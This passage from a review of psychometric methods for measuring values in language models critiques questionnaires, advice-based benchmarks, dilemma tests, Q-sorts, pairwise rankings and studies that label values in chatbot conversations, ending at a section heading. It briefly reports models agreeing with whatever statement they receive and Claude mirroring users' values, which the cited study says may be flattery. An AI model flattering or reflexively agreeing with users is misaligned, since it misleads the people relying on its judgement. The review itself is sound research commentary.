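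GLM-4.7 favoured different values when it rated responses, chose between them and wrote its own. In one situation, it gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs of responses, another response won all eight of its comparisons. Its own answer recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. Across all the situations, its leading values were stimulation and benevolence in the ratings, self-direction and benevolence in the choices, and security and achievement in the free answers, so an average of the three profiles would not describe any of them.

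Ratings and choices agreed best. In ten configurations, the link between them met all the study's criteria, and these configurations typically chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time. Another seven showed a positive link but failed at least one criterion, and 18 gave too few usable answers. Across the ten values, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.04 between PVQ scores and free answers.

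The last figure compares two methods that differ in subject as well as format. The PVQ covers life in general, while most of the situations pose a specific problem. Any sensible advice about a divorce, for example, will mention security, whatever the adviser values most. The comparison between ratings and free answers is fairer because both concern the same situations.

Part of the gap also comes from the scoring methods. *STONIC* used five automatic methods to label the same free answers with Schwartz's values. One method found no value in 47% of the answers, while another found several in 96%. Four of the methods agreed with the fifth on an answer's leading value between 31% and 82% of the time. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which values were present in 200 answers.

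The study concludes, with good support, that researchers should keep the profiles from different methods separate until they have shown that the methods agree. It does not claim that the models lack a common value profile, because none of the configurations had enough scorable free answers in all four collections of situations to test that properly.

### What remains stable

Models' rankings on these inventories are more stable than their absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues report that the order of the models stayed largely the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A test whose exact scores mean little may therefore still be useful for finding out which of two models leans further towards secular values.

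Models' rankings are only partly stable across settings. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Trhlik and colleagues that ranked nine models on emotions and personality traits in five settings. Agreement between the settings, measured by Kendall's *W*, averaged 0.66, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.58 between two settings. It ranged from 0.36 for one trait to 0.90 for another, so researchers have to check stability separately for each scale.

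*STONIC* also found continuity within models. All 17 model configurations with adequate data favoured their own earlier answers when later asked to choose between those and the alternatives. The median score was 0.79, where 1 means that the model always chose its own answer in both presentation orders. The same priorities could have guided the original answers and the later choices, but a preference for familiar phrasing could also produce this result.

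Human answers depend on context too. The students who repeated Rokeach's first list after seven weeks put much of it in a different order, and in the European pilot a phrase about impressing other people lowered achievement to ninth place. Psychologists responded by writing better items and averaging over more of them, not by concluding that people have no values, and researchers can do the same for models. But a human retest follows weeks of ordinary life, whereas some of the shifts in models come from swapping two letters, which psychologists would not count as a change of context.

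A score can also be useful without implying that the model has a lasting disposition. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* defines a construct in a model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", close to the idea of an expressed value. Under this definition, a researcher might report that a model rated universalism above power in 98 of 100 runs of the PVQ-RR, in English, with no persona and with the answer options in both orders. Others could check that result. The researcher would need separate tests to find out whether the model ranks the two values the same way in Russian or when giving advice about a divorce.

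## Questions and sorting tasks written for models

Self-ratings are sensitive to wording and option order, and many models also tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. Didenko and colleagues describe a test of 56 models on 29 questionnaires, some of which include reversed items, where agreement counts against the trait. A person who agrees with "I keep my things tidy" will usually disagree with "I leave my things lying around". People's average ratings of the two kinds of item therefore correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, while the models' ratings correlated positively, between 0.61 and 0.81.

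Users ask a chatbot what they should do, or have it choose or write something for them, but they rarely ask it to rate its own character. Researchers have therefore written tasks in which a model gives advice, chooses between actions or puts statements in order.

### Turning a questionnaire into requests for advice

For *ValueBench*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 44 existing inventories, which cover 453 values, traits and beliefs about the world, and had a language model rewrite each item as a user's question. "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" could become "Should I lead a clearly structured life?" The tested model answered in its own words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how far each answer leaned towards yes, from 0 to 10. A value's score is the average rating of its items, after subtracting the rating of any item that opposes the value from 10. If two supporting items are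 rated 8 and 7 and an opposing one is rated 4, the value scores (8 + 7 + 6)/3 = 7.

The validation was weak. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also one of the six models under test, agreed with human annotators on the relative scores of answers in 80% of a random sample. On the items from the 40-item PVQ, all six models scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism, and low on power.

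The result for security is surprising because it ranks only fifth in the self-rated profiles in *STONIC*. The likely reason for the difference is that advice concerns the user's welfare. A financial adviser who gambles may still tell clients to save. Ren and colleagues also give an example in which a model's self-rating conflicts with its advice on the same item. They prefer the advice because it can affect users, which is a good reason to study it but doesn't make it a better measure of the model's own priorities.

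### Letting people's answers decide what an item measures

Anyone who writes new items has to establish which value each one measures, usually by having people or a language model read and label the text. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such labels reflect the labeller's stereotypes, and uses correlations instead.

The researchers selected 104 real queries, half from conversations with chatbots and half from people who had written to a Reddit forum or the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query, 520 in total. About 46 of the 681 participants rated each response on the PVQ's six-point scale for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The participants then completed the 21-item PVQ. A response became an item for a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.3 with people's scores on that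 value.

One query came from a user who spent money impulsively when bored and wanted alternatives. One of the responses recommended free adventures such as urban exploration, photography challenges and geocaching. Its ratings correlated with the ten values as follows:

| Value | Correlation | Value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | +0.345 | Benevolence | −0.082 |
| Stimulation | +0.275 | Power | −0.143 |
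| Self-direction | +0.132 | Tradition | −0.213 |
| Achievement | +0.023 | Security | −0.335 |
| Universalism | 0.000 | Conformity | −0.010 |

The response therefore became an item for hedonism only. Someone labelling it by its content would probably have chosen stimulation, which just missed the threshold.

The researcher asks the model how similar the response is to its own thoughts, using three prompts with the answer options in both orders, which gives six ratings. If these are 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, the researcher combines their average, 4.67, with the ratings for the other hedonism items to get the hedonism score, and then centres the scores. The situations are more realistic than the PVQ's, but the model is still describing itself.

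Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction ranked highest, and tradition, power and achievement lowest. Han and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas and compared the results with those of 37,498 respondents to the European Social Survey. Left-wing and right-wing personas differed by 0.74 points on hedonism, compared with 0.03 for left-wing and right-wing respondents. The two comparisons used different items, but the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that GPT-4o exaggerates political differences.

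The selection of items is less reliable than it looks. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 is only just significant. If none of the responses were related to any value, about 4% of the 5,200 correlations (roughly 220) would still pass the threshold in either direction. The study found 549, so up to two-fifths of them could be due to chance.

As a check, the researchers looked at responses that correlated with more than one value. Values that correlated with the same response in the same direction were on average 1.59 steps apart on Schwartz's circle, and those that correlated in opposite directions were 3.54 steps apart. But chance correlations could produce the same pattern, because the raters' own value scores already follow the circle. A response that correlated with power by chance would also tend to correlate negatively with universalism.

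The reported reliability has a similar weakness. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, but all the items for a value are scored in the same direction, so a tendency to agree raises alpha. In the 56-model test, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on questionnaires without reversed items and fell towards zero on those balanced with reversed items.

Even a real correlation among people may not carry over to models. One response advises a lonely user to contact family, old friends or colleagues. Raters who found it similar to their own thoughts tended to value achievement (+0.488) and power (+0.374), so a model that endorses the advice scores higher on both. Ambitious people may think of old contacts first when they are lonely, but a model could endorse the advice simply because it is good.

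An experiment with steering prompts supports this worry. When the researchers told GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. It is at least as likely that the benevolence items don't measure what a model does when it is prompted to be kind, since when Rozen's team told models to hold one value, they generally rated that value and its neighbours highly.

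The evidence against the labels is also weaker than it first appears. In samples of 20 items from each of two older datasets, only one item from the first and two from the second correlated with the value on their label. But each item had only 40 raters, too few to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.3, so some of the other items may also be labelled correctly.

### Dilemmas with and without a preferred answer

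Another approach is to describe a situation and have the model decide what to do. In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues offer the model two defensible actions and count how often it chooses each. The scenarios measure two dimensions from the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as personal autonomy, equality and having a say.

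The design has 224 scenarios, one for each combination of seven themes (such as family or work), four roles and eight narrower aspects of the two dimensions. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the scenarios and three experts reviewed them. A model's score on a dimension is the share of its choices that fall at one end. A model that picked the emancipative option in 84 of 112 choices would score 0.75.

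Twenty models answered each scenario at least 30 times, in English and at a temperature of zero. The order of the models stayed largely the same across conditions, but some models' scores were much steadier than others'. Changing the role affected the emancipative score 6.5 times as much in the most sensitive model as in the least sensitive.

However, the options always appeared in the same order. Didenko and colleagues could identify the counted end from the wording in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them. If one model chose the second option 60% of the time regardless of content, and another chose it 40% of the time, they would score about 0.58 and 0.42 on those scenarios without any difference in values. The first model would also rank above the second across themes and roles, so the stable ranking could partly reflect a stable preference for one position. A pilot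 found no substantial order effect, but its size and results are missing from the records. Reversing the options in half of the runs would have dealt with most of this problem without adding requests.

GYROval also has no human scores. It can show that one model chooses secular options more often than another, but not whether either model's answers resemble those of people in any country.

In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote dilemmas in which several values conflict, and designated a preferred answer. They started with 158 value concepts, drawing on Rokeach's terminal values and the work of Schwartz, the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the philosopher Max Scheler. Language models and human annotators turned these concepts into 10,000 dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer's products have poisoned a river. The government will ban the products within three months, farmers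 distrust the alternatives, his father accuses him of betraying the family, and his competitors threaten a boycott.

The tested model writes what it would do and why. Each dilemma has four possible actions, and each action has a list of about 13 considerations, covering consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility. Two other language models decide which actions the answer matches and how many of the listed considerations it mentions. The score for a matched action is the percentage mentioned, and the final score is a weighted average in which the action closest to "universal values", as the annotators judged it, has a weight of 1.5 and the others 1. An answer that covers 70% of the considerations for the preferred action and 50% for another scores

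(1.5 × 70 + 50)/2.5 = 62.

In a check of 500 answers by GPT-5.1, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.74 to 0.86 on the five kinds of consideration. Among eight models, GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, about 65.6, and ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1.6 had the lowest, about 55.5. Overall, the models scored lowest on feasibility.

These scores measure thoroughness more than values. When an answer matches only one action, the weight cancels out of the average. A model that chose to keep selling the pesticides and covered 80% of the considerations listed for that action would score 80, higher than one that chose the preferred action and covered 70%. The formula also does not compare one value with another. A high score on the dilemmas classified under equality indicates that a model argued them fully, but not whether it puts equality above freedom, as Rokeach's ranking would.

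### Sorting 140 statements

A Q-sort restores the forced choice of a ranking. Respondents place statements in columns from least to most important, and each column holds a fixed number. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's 19 values and used these columns:

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
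| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Only eight statements can receive +4, so a model cannot agree strongly with everything. The scores are ipsative, like Rokeach's ranks, and every sort adds up to zero. But respondents don't have to invent an order for the 28 statements in the middle column, where people's rankings tend to be least stable.

Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements on a screen. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families instead ranked all 140, and a program put the first eight in +4, the next 12 in +3 and so on. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 sorts.

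The researchers then correlated people's sorts with one another and used factor analysis to group people who had sorted the statements alike. They found three shared outlooks, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Leaving out one person at a time hardly changed these outlooks, but five people are too few to establish how common the third is.

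A statement's positions in the three outlooks are its coordinates on a human map. Zheng and colleagues made a corresponding map for each model and compared it with the human map, partly by the alignment method that Rozen's team used and partly by correlating the distances between statements. Similarity to the human map varied considerably between model families, and models with good overall scores could still differ from it on particular groups of values. Changing the wording of the prompt also noticeably changed the results.

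Each model's map is based on differences between its own ten sorts, whereas the human map is based on the outlooks of different people. A model that produced exactly the Empathic Protection sort ten times would have no variation to map, so its similarity score would be undefined. For such cases, the study correlates the model's average sort with each human outlook and reports the best match. This simpler figure is easier to interpret for all the models because it directly compares a model's priorities with people's.

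### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Ranking 140 statements in one answer is a long task, and a researcher can instead ask for many choices between two values. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a ranking. It gives each value a strength, θ, and assumes that the probability of choosing value A over value B is

P(A over B) = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B)).

The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A is therefore θ_A − θ_B. Suppose a language model makes 60 choices between each pair of three values:

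| Pair | Choices for the first value | Choices for the second value |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and freedom | 40 | 20 |
| Freedom and wisdom | 40 | 20 |
| Equality and wisdom | 48 | 12 |

Only differences between strengths matter, so wisdom can have a strength of 0. The odds of freedom over wisdom are 2 to 1, which gives freedom a strength of ln 2, or 0.69. The odds of equality over freedom are also 2 to 1, so equality is another 0.69 higher, at 1.39. The formula predicts odds of 4 to 1 for equality over wisdom, or 48 choices out of 60, which matches the table.

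Real choices seldom fit the formula exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. These strengths show how far apart the values are, which a ranking does not. But if the model chose equality over freedom, freedom over wisdom and wisdom over equality, each 40 times out of 60, all three strengths would be equal. The formula would then predict an even split for every pair instead of the observed 40 to 20. Researchers therefore need to check how well the strengths predict choices left out of the calculation.

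Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, ran this check on a public dataset of 43,960 questions. Each question puts two of 3,302 values in competition, and a grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each one. He added a term for questions whose wording favours one side. A single ranking described some models much better than others. Guessing would predict the winner in 50% of unseen contests, while the strengths predicted it in 88.1% for Grok-4, 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only 62.4% for o4-mini.

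The difference in strengths also shows how firm a preference is. Grok-4 had a strength of 3.69 for "dramatic craft" and −3.41 for "narrative restraint", which implies that it would favour the first in 99.9% of contests. GPT-4.1-mini's strengths of 1.71 and −0.02 imply 85%.

These numbers are more precise than the data justify. Each value appears in only about 27 questions on average, and most of the 5.4 million possible pairs are never compared. A question can also compare values other than the ones really in conflict. In one, a volunteer on a police case asks how to recover deleted files, and the values compared are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude declined to give technical details, and its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. That counts as a win for legal justice, although Claude probably declined out of caution about misuse.

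### Human categories or the models' own?

Most of these instruments borrow their categories from research on people. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Human Norms* that these categories may miss what is distinctive about models. Hedonism and tradition have little relevance to a chatbot, and accuracy, which is highly relevant, is not among Schwartz's ten values.

They therefore had more than 30 models complete sentences such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". Varying settings such as temperature produced 525 "respondents" and 43,884 words, which the researchers reduced to 197 distinct value terms. Factor analysis and a grouping by meaning sorted the terms into three dimensions:

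- competence, with words such as "accuracy", "efficiency" and "helpful",
- character, with words such as "empathy", "kindness" and "patience",
- integrity, with words such as "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability".

To measure these dimensions, the researchers had models finish 50 other sentences, such as "My greatest worry is", and GPT-4 scored the endings. Its scores agreed well with human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). Competence was the strongest dimension, especially in larger models.

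Models without fine-tuning gave more varied words than fine-tuned models, and the words fell into four dimensions resembling Schwartz's two oppositions. This suggests that the three dimensions come largely from fine-tuning, and a model that lists "helpful" and "unbiased" may be repeating its developer's description of a good assistant. Counting one model at different settings as several respondents is also pseudoreplication.

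Zheng and colleagues reply that people and models can be compared only if both respond to the same statements. Nobody knows how people would score on Biedma's dimensions, so a model's high score for competence cannot show whether it puts more weight on competence than people do. The objection is sound, but researchers could answer it by giving the new items to people. The categories may not be very foreign to people, since they resemble Rokeach's division of instrumental values into competence and morality.

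In the 1990s, Schwartz invited local researchers to add values they thought were missing, and nearly all of the additions fell into existing regions of his circle. Researchers could test items on accuracy and transparency the same way, with both people and models. If the items formed their own region only in the models' answers, the case for separate categories would be much stronger.

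## Reading values from what models write

All these instruments give a model items or situations that a researcher has written. A researcher can instead collect what the model writes in ordinary use and label the values in it. This removes the effect of a model's habit of agreeing with statements or favouring the option labelled "A", but the scores then depend on the labeller, which in recent studies is usually another language model.

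### From a reply to a score

Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job as an accountant and open a bakery. A chatbot answers: "Keep the job for now and sell your bread at weekends. Save six months' pay first, so that your family is safe if the bakery fails. But don't let your parents' idea of a proper career decide this for you." To turn this invented reply into value scores, a researcher

1. selects it for analysis because it calls for judgement, and leaves out replies that only report facts,
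2. extracts short statements that express a value, such as "savings should protect one's family",
3. maps each statement to one or more values on a list,
4. judges whether the statement supports or opposes each of those values,
5. combines the results over all the statements, and then over many replies.

The values extracted from a text depend on how much the labeller may infer. The labeller's instructions in *VAL-Bench* (2025), a test of consistency in models' beliefs, distinguish values that a text states from values that its phrasing implies. The bakery reply states that the family should be safe, and its advice to keep the job implies that a steady income matters.

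To judge support and opposition, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, use a labeller that estimates how probable it is that a statement supports a value, opposes it or is neutral. The statement's score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. With invented probabilities, the bakery reply might score as follows:

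| Statement | Value | Supports | Opposes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a steady income while trying something new | Security | 0.92 | 0.02 | +0.90 |
| Savings should protect one's family | Security | 0.85 | 0.05 | +0.80 |
| Savings should protect one's family | Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.05 | +0.60 |
| Choose a career for oneself | Self-direction | 0.95 | 0.01 | +0.94 |
| Choose a career for oneself | Conformity | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |

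The averages are 0.94 for self-direction, 0.85 for security, 0.60 for benevolence and −0.60 for conformity. Schwartz's other six values get no score, because nothing in the reply concerns them.

Self-direction ranks first, even though the reply advises the user to keep her job. The score reflects the labeller's confidence that a statement supports a value, not how much weight that value has in the reply. If supportive statements were counted instead, security would rank first, with two. The ranking can therefore depend on how the scores are calculated as well as on the text.

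### Counting words

An older method labels text with a dictionary instead of a model. Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl (2023), in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?*, used a dictionary of 1,068 words, each assigned to one of Schwartz's ten values. "Alarm" and "danger", for example, count towards security. The researchers asked the model behind ChatGPT to elaborate on each item of the PVQ-RR five times, and counted the dictionary words in the 285 texts it produced.

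The texts for each value contained more words for that value than for any other. On average, about 42% of the value words belonged to the intended value, whereas an even spread over ten values would give 10%. Universalism words were the most common overall (1,385) and tradition words the rarest (322). Fischer and colleagues found little evidence of explicit bias.

Because each prompt supplied the value, the experiment shows that ChatGPT kept to the subject but doesn't show which values it favours. The totals also depend partly on the dictionary, which has 140 words for self-direction and 85 for security.

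Word lists also ignore context. "Society" counts towards universalism, which may partly explain why some texts about conformity and security scored high on it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a pupil who finds some money and hands it to a police officer. The dictionary counts "money" towards power, whereas their language model labels the act as benevolence.

### Values in conversations with Claude

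Anthropic has access to its users' conversations with Claude. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 of these conversations from about a week in February 2025. Of these, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used a model to remove the mainly factual conversations, which left 308,210.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled the values in each conversation with short phrases. For example, if a user complained that her job did not suit her and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the labeller looked for both stated and implied values in Claude's replies but only stated values in users' messages. For the same reason, no person read the conversations, the labeller omitted private details, and the researchers dropped labels that appeared in only a few conversations.

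The procedure found 3,307 distinct values for Claude and 2,483 for users. To organise Claude's values, the researchers converted each label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped labels with similar numbers. This gave 266 clusters, which they combined into 26 and then into five broad categories: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and reasoning), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all occurrences. The table gives the share of conversations in which Claude and its users expressed some of the most common individual values:

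| Value | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 1.0% or less |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |

Claude's values and users' values are not directly comparable, because only Claude's include implied ones. Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent for every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists. They also found many values, such as "strategic thinking", that inventories for people seldom include.

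Most of the 3,307 labels are not values in Schwartz's sense, because they don't apply across many situations. Three-quarters of them appeared less than 0.04% of the time. The few common ones apply widely, but two of them, "professionalism" and "thoroughness", describe how to do a job well more than what is worth wanting.

### How the task and the user change the values

To find out which values are typical of which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value and a task occurred together (*O*) with how often they would if they were unrelated (*E*). The statistic is

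*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

where *p* and *q* are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 conversations concern relationships and that "healthy boundaries" appears in 100. Chance would produce two conversations with both. If there are 30, *r* is 28/√(2 × 0.99 × 0.98), or about 20. The study's threshold for significance was 4.33.

"Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "human agency" was typical of discussions about the ethics of technology. "Historical accuracy" had an *r* of 24.55 for analyses of controversial historical events. However, a high *r* does not necessarily indicate a strong link, because *r* also grows with sample size. Ten times as many conversations with the same proportions would raise *r* in the invented example from 20 to about 64. Some of these links also come from the task, since any competent answer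 about a disputed event has to consider historical accuracy.

Claude's values also varied with the user's. When users expressed "authenticity", Claude often did too, but when users expressed "deception", Claude tended to express "honesty" and "harm prevention". Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5% and reframed them in 6.6%. It resisted them mildly in 2.4% and strongly in 3.0%, typically when users wanted harmful or unethical content. Ethical and epistemic values were more often explicit when Claude resisted or reframed what a user wanted.

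Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive conversations in which the user expressed one, but in only 1.2% of those in which Claude strongly resisted the user. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is an appropriate response to users or flattery. Either way, the profile of Claude's values partly reflects the values of its users.

The labels are not entirely consistent. The labels for Claude's responses imply that users expressed values in 64.3% of conversations, but the separate extraction of users' values found some in only 45.1%. This may be because the extraction counted only stated values.

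### Claude as the labeller

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover one family of models over a short period, and that developers cannot use the method before release because it needs real conversations. They also note that a conversation is not enough to establish fully which values underlie a reply, and that short English labels may represent other cultures poorly.

They also acknowledge that Claude labelled conversations from its own model family. A model trained to be helpful may find helpfulness too readily, though they suggest that it may also understand the principles behind the replies better than another model would. Labellers from other developers could test this on the same conversations, but the privacy protections make that difficult for outsiders.

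Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This shows that the labels were acceptable, but another labeller might have chosen different ones, since a label like "helpfulness" fits almost any useful reply.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) borrows these categories to label models' arguments about everyday dilemmas, and warns that the categories come from assistant-style chats with one model family.

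Anthropic followed up with a comparison of models and languages in *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026). The sample contained roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages, labelled with 339 grouped values. Anthropic reduced these values to a few axes based on which ones occur together. For example, replies labelled "warm" are often also labelled "encouraging".

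This sample suits comparison better because it represents each model and language equally. The study found systematic differences between models and between languages. But according to The Decoder, the four axes captured only about 15% of the variation that remained after controlling for task, topic and users' values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not fully rule out that the model labels some languages differently from others.

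### Generative psychometrics

Ye and colleagues call their method generative psychometrics. GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts the statements, and ValueLlama, a smaller model they fine-tuned on examples from earlier value datasets, judges them. They tested ValueLlama on 200 items for 50 values that they had kept out of its training. It correctly judged whether an item concerned a value 90.0% of the time, and whether the item supported or opposed the value 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%. On the second task, always answering "supports" would have scored 73%.

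The method agreed poorly with the word dictionary on 791 blogs by human authors. The two methods' scores for the same higher-order group of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09, and chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.07 in a sample of this size. The dictionary's crudeness may partly explain the weak agreement, but the result does little to validate the new method.

Ye and colleagues tested 17 language models with their method, generative psychometrics, and compared it with self-report questionnaires and ValueBench's requests for advice. They checked whether the scores followed Schwartz's circle. With the questionnaires and ValueBench, almost all the correlations were positive, even between values far apart on the circle, and centring did not make them fit the theory. Generative psychometrics came closer to the expected pattern.

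However, the pattern may come from the labeller rather than the models. Ye and colleagues themselves suggest that ValueLlama has learned how values are related and applies those relations when it labels text. If it tends to find opposition to power wherever it finds kindness, it will produce part of the circle from almost any text. Researchers could test this by having it label texts that combine values at random.

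Generative psychometrics also predicted safety best. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the 17 models' relative safety, as measured by the benchmark SALAD-Bench, from their value scores. Over 30 random splits of the data, its accuracy was 56.7% with questionnaire scores, 67.8% with ValueBench scores and 85.6% with generative psychometrics. Hofstede's scheme of cultural values predicted safety better than Schwartz's. Within Hofstede's scheme, long-term orientation was associated with higher safety scores. Masculinity, his term for putting competition and success above care and modesty, was associated with lower scores.

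The comparison favours generative psychometrics because its value scores came from replies to 100 prompts from the same benchmark's data. Refusing a dangerous request can therefore affect both a model's safety score and its value scores, while a questionnaire contains no such request. The published accuracies are also each method's best across the value schemes, and those for questionnaires varied by ±26 points across splits. The comparison covered only 17 models, so the advantage of Hofstede's scheme needs to be retested before it could justify abandoning Schwartz's.

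### Which values labellers confuse

All of this assumes that models can recognise values in text. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short Russian texts about everyday situations and sensitive subjects. ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini first labelled 43,165 candidate texts with Schwartz's ten values. They chose the same value for only 14,516, about a third, partly because GPT-4.1-mini could also answer "none". The researchers kept 100 of the agreed texts for each value.

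Twenty other model runs then named the main value in each of the 1,000 texts. On average, they matched the agreed label for 68.3% of the texts and included it in their top three choices for 89.2%. Gemma-4-26B did best, with 85.9% correct. In about half of the errors (50.9%), the models chose a value next to the agreed one on the circle. That share would have been 24.4% if the errors had come only from overusing certain labels.

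Several of the confusions ran mainly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models chose | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

For instance, a demand for equal treatment of everyone can become a wish to be kind to particular people. One-sided errors like this do not cancel out in a large sample. Universalism was the right answer for 10% of the texts but received only 5.8% of the labels. In the combined profile, openness to change was 4.9 percentage points too high and conservation was 3.0 points too low.

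The errors also varied greatly between labellers. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. Two studies of the same chatbot could therefore report different values just because they used different labellers.

People find the task hard too. Two annotators labelled each text independently, and they chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. Individual annotators matched the agreed label 78.1% of the time, more often than the average model. However, they had definitions and examples, whereas the models saw only the names of the values. The test also used clear cases, on which two models had already agreed, so ordinary text should be harder.

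These results also show why high approval rates are weak evidence that a model's labels are right. When several labels are defensible, a reviewer can approve one she would not have chosen herself. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of dilemmas posted on Reddit, the researchers reviewed GPT-4o's value labels together with its reasoning and approved 92% of them. In the Russian study, at least one of the two annotators chose the agreed label for 95.0% of the texts, but both chose it for only 61.1%.

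### Comparing a person's chats with their questionnaire

When the text comes from a person, researchers can compare the labeller's conclusions with that person's own answers. Yun and colleagues had 20 people, all in their twenties, chat with a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, they sent it 159 messages over 24 days. The bot's instructions did not mention values. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to the PVQ-RR.

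The predictions matched people's own answers exactly in 30.1% of cases and came within one point in 63.6%. Random guessing among the six options would match exactly in about 17% of cases and come within one point in at most 50%.

A better measure is weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and gives large errors more weight. It ranged from 0.48 for humility to 0.01 for freedom of thought. Predictions for freedom of thought were still within one point 74.6% of the time, probably because nearly everyone rates it highly, so the model could come close without distinguishing one person from another.

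The predicted and reported values had a rank correlation of about 0.58. But people in most countries order their values similarly, so predicting the average profile for everyone might do as well. The study did not report this comparison.

Many of the model's errors came from assuming that participants did not care about subjects they had not mentioned. One man rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model again predicted 2. It also used one participant's cheap kebab as evidence that he did not care about wealth. Overall, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. This bias resembles the excess of openness and shortage of conservation in the Russian study. If labellers make the same error with chatbots' replies, they will make chatbots look more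 open to change than the replies justify.

The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their questionnaire answers and 5 preferred the one from the model. One of those five then realised that she had misread some of the questionnaire items.

### What text gives and what it loses

A model's ordinary text is what its users receive, and it can reveal values that no inventory lists, such as "epistemic humility". Researchers can also analyse saved replies from a model that is no longer available to answer a questionnaire.

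Studies of ordinary conversations lose an inventory's fixed set of items because users decide what each model writes about. Suppose two models both express clarity in 30% of replies about programming and 5% of replies about relationships. If programming makes up 80% of one model's replies and 20% of the other's, and relationships make up the rest, clarity will appear in 25% of the first model's replies and 10% of the second's. The models would appear to have different priorities although they behave identically in each task. Anthropic's follow-up corrects for such differences statistically. Ye and colleagues instead put the same questions to every model, which controls the situation but no longer shows what models express in ordinary use.

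Researchers can compare a model's PVQ-RR scores with people's, but they also lack a human norm for the values expressed in text. Nobody knows, for example, how often human advisers would express helpfulness or transparency in reply to Claude's users. To find out, researchers could have people answer a sample of the same requests, then give both sets of replies to labellers without telling them which came from the model.

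## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

A developer who reads that a model scores low on power will probably hope that its behaviour matches the score. The extent to which scores predict behaviour is called predictive validity, and psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Their results give a realistic standard for models, because it would be unfair to expect a model's scores to predict its behaviour better than a person's scores do.

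### How well values predict what people do

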